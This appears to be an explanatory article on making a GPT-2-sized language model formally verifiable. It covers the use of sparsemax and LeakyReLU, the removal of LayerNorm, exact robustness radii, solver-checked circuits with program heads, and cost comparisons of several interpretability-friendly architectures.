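$$A_{ij} = \max(s_{ij} - \tau_i,\, 0), \qquad \tau_i \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

For scores of (2, 0, 0), the threshold is 1 and the weights are (1, 0, 0), compared with about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) under softmax. Raising one score can still lower the other weights, because the threshold depends on the scores, but the function is linear between the points where a weight becomes zero or nonzero. A score well below the threshold has no effect.

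Somani replaced GELU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant and leaves positive ones unchanged. Somani first tried replacing LayerNorm with functions that could be trained from scratch. Functions that clamped each coordinate kept training stable but lost too much information about size. The best candidate was BandNorm, which centers the vector and then limits the total of its positive and its negative coordinates. It still performed much worse than LayerNorm, so Somani trained a model with LayerNorm and then removed all 25 normalization layers by fine-tuning.

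| Model | OpenWebText loss | Difference from baseline | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.134 | – | 53.0 |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | +0.063 | 55.7 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | +0.063 | 57.2 |
| BandNorm, trained from scratch | 3.318 | +0.184 | 61.9 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed | 3.206 | +0.072 | 52.5 |

Sparsemax accounts for most of the final model's gap. Removing LayerNorm added only 0.0087, but this probably understates its effect. During the removal run, the model trained for another 5,000 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, and Somani compared the result with the model before those steps rather than with an equally fine-tuned control. Somani says the extra training may be a reason for the better WikiText score, and it could also have lowered the OpenWebText loss.

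The fixed scales rose from about 0.03 in the early layers to 0.30 near the output, so the growth of the residual stream with depth is now built into the weights.

### An exact robustness radius

Without a final normalization, each logit is a linear function of the final residual stream $r$:

$$\ell_t(r) = u_t\cdot r + b_t$$

Let $y$ be the token the circuit prefers, and let $m_{y,t} = \ell_y(r) - \ell_t(r)$ be its lead over another candidate $t$. If every coordinate of the stream can change by up to $\epsilon$, the most harmful change moves each coordinate against the sign of the matching entry in $u_y - u_t$. This lowers the lead by $\epsilon\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The choice is therefore safe for every change smaller than

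$$\rho = \min_{t\ne y} \frac{m_{y,t}}{\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1}$$

For example, if the lead is 0.6 and $u_y-u_t = (2,-1,1)$, the radius is $0.6/4 = 0.15$.

BandNorm made such proofs unreliable. In a test model with about 8,000 parameters, half of the inputs were so close to a BandNorm switching point that the solver's result was inconclusive, even for changes of 0.001. A norm-free version passed for every tested change up to 0.01.

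Somani's comparison shows an advantage over BandNorm, but not necessarily over every kind of normalization. If the unembedding has no bias, a final RMSNorm divides all logits by the same positive number, which cannot change their order. The same formula would then give an exact radius for the model, once the RMSNorm gain is folded into the unembedding. LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ prevents this because it adds a term to each logit that does not scale with the rest.

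### Exact circuits were hard to find

Somani looked for circuits for two tasks, choosing a single or double closing quote and choosing a square or curly closing bracket. Each circuit had to give the correct answer on every prompt, including new ones. When a circuit failed, Somani added the prompts from that test to the development set and tested the next circuit on new prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
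|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit answered every prompt correctly, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads and 340 connections. The quote circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt. Both tasks require the model to find an opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference probably comes from how this model spreads the two behaviors over its components.

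Encoding the circuits was another obstacle because, at GPT-2's width of 768, the products of queries and keys, and of attention weights and values, made the formulas too large for the solver.

### Replacing an attention head with a program

Somani's solution was the program head, in which a short rule based on token identities and positions sets where the head attends, while learned matrices still determine what it moves. The attention weights are therefore constants for a given prompt, so the path through the head is linear.

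Somani replaced two heads of the quote circuit with programs in this way and fine-tuned the whole model. The model recovered its accuracy, but removing both programs then made no difference to its answers, because other components could do the same job. To check whether fine-tuning had created this redundancy, Somani removed the same two heads from the earlier norm-free model. It still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly, so the redundancy existed before the fine-tuning.

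The final version froze all parameters except the output and value matrices of the program heads. When the programs are removed, everything learned in this stage disappears too, so training cannot have created a new way around them. The model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and one of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three connections:

$$\text{embedding} \to \text{first MLP} \to \text{program head} \to \text{logits}$$

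Somani verified four properties of this circuit:

- It chooses the same quote as a simple reference program on all 1,280 prompts.
- Changes to irrelevant text within the set do not affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary, since removing any one of them changes the answer on 640 prompts.
- No change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final residual stream can change its choice. The smallest radius was 0.0151 and the median was 0.0226.

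The whole check took 67 seconds. For each prompt, the program's choice and the sign of every LeakyReLU input are known, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. An earlier encoding that kept more of the computation symbolic took 494 seconds to build for a single prompt.

Somani's circuit has the same outline as the one Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model, with an early MLP that recognizes the quote and a later head that copies its type. The numbers of connections aren't comparable, because Somani counts connections between whole components, including a first MLP with thousands of neurons, while Gao and colleagues count individual weights. Somani's circuit is easier to check, but the one Gao and colleagues found explains more of what happens inside the MLP.

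### How much the proof covers

Somani notes that the verified circuit belongs to a modified model and that the proof does not establish how the original model's attention works. The proof covers only the choice between two tokens on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, all of which were also used to build the circuit. The solver found a counterexample among short artificial inputs outside that set. The redundant route remains in the full model, and there is no verified bracket circuit at this scale.

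Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would give nearly the same assurance for most of these properties. The robustness result adds more because it covers infinitely many changes, but only changes at the last step, after the MLP and the attention head.

A solver can be more useful for testing a proposed explanation on inputs that the researcher did not think of. Somani trained small networks to imitate two circuits from the weight-sparse models and wrote a short program to explain each circuit. Both programs matched all the example data. The solver proved the bracket program correct for every input in a limited range, but it found a counterexample to the quote program. When the input had a double quote between two exclamation marks, the program output a double quote, while the original circuit and its imitation both output a single quote. The proof for the bracket program is about the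 imitation, so it applies to the original circuit only as far as the two agree.

### Cost and scale

The costs are hard to compare directly because the experiments used different data and measures, but they differ enough to show a pattern.

| Design | Largest language model tested | Reported cost | Nonlinear parts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyT | 70 billion parameters | Loss up to 0.01 higher | Tanh, softmax, MLP |
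| Derf | 124 million | No increase in validation loss | Erf, softmax, MLP |
| Bilinear MLP and attention | About 500 million | About 4% more data | Products, RMSNorm, query-key normalization |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, no normalization | GPT-2 Small size | Loss 0.072 higher | Switching points, query-key and weight-value products |
| The same with program heads | GPT-2 Small size | Loss about 0.11 higher | As above, except in the replaced heads |
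| Weight-sparse | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | RMSNorm, softmax, GELU |

DyT is the only one of these designs tested at the size of a large modern model, and it helps circuit analysis the least. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on only 200 billion tokens, far fewer than is usual for a model that size, so the comparison doesn't show whether DyT performs as well over a full training run.

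Installing and calibrating program heads for one behavior on a fixed set of prompts raised the perplexity from 24.7 to 25.6, a loss increase of about 0.036. That is four times the reported increase from removing all the normalization layers. Loss could rise much more in a model with many verified behaviors, unless the same program heads served several of them.

Bilinear models currently offer the best balance of exactness, performance and scale. They give exact formulas that hold for every input, with a small measured loss in performance, and the 500-million-parameter versions are larger than models of any other design except DyT. But the clearest circuits have been found in much smaller bilinear models, and the larger ones still normalize their residual streams, queries and keys.
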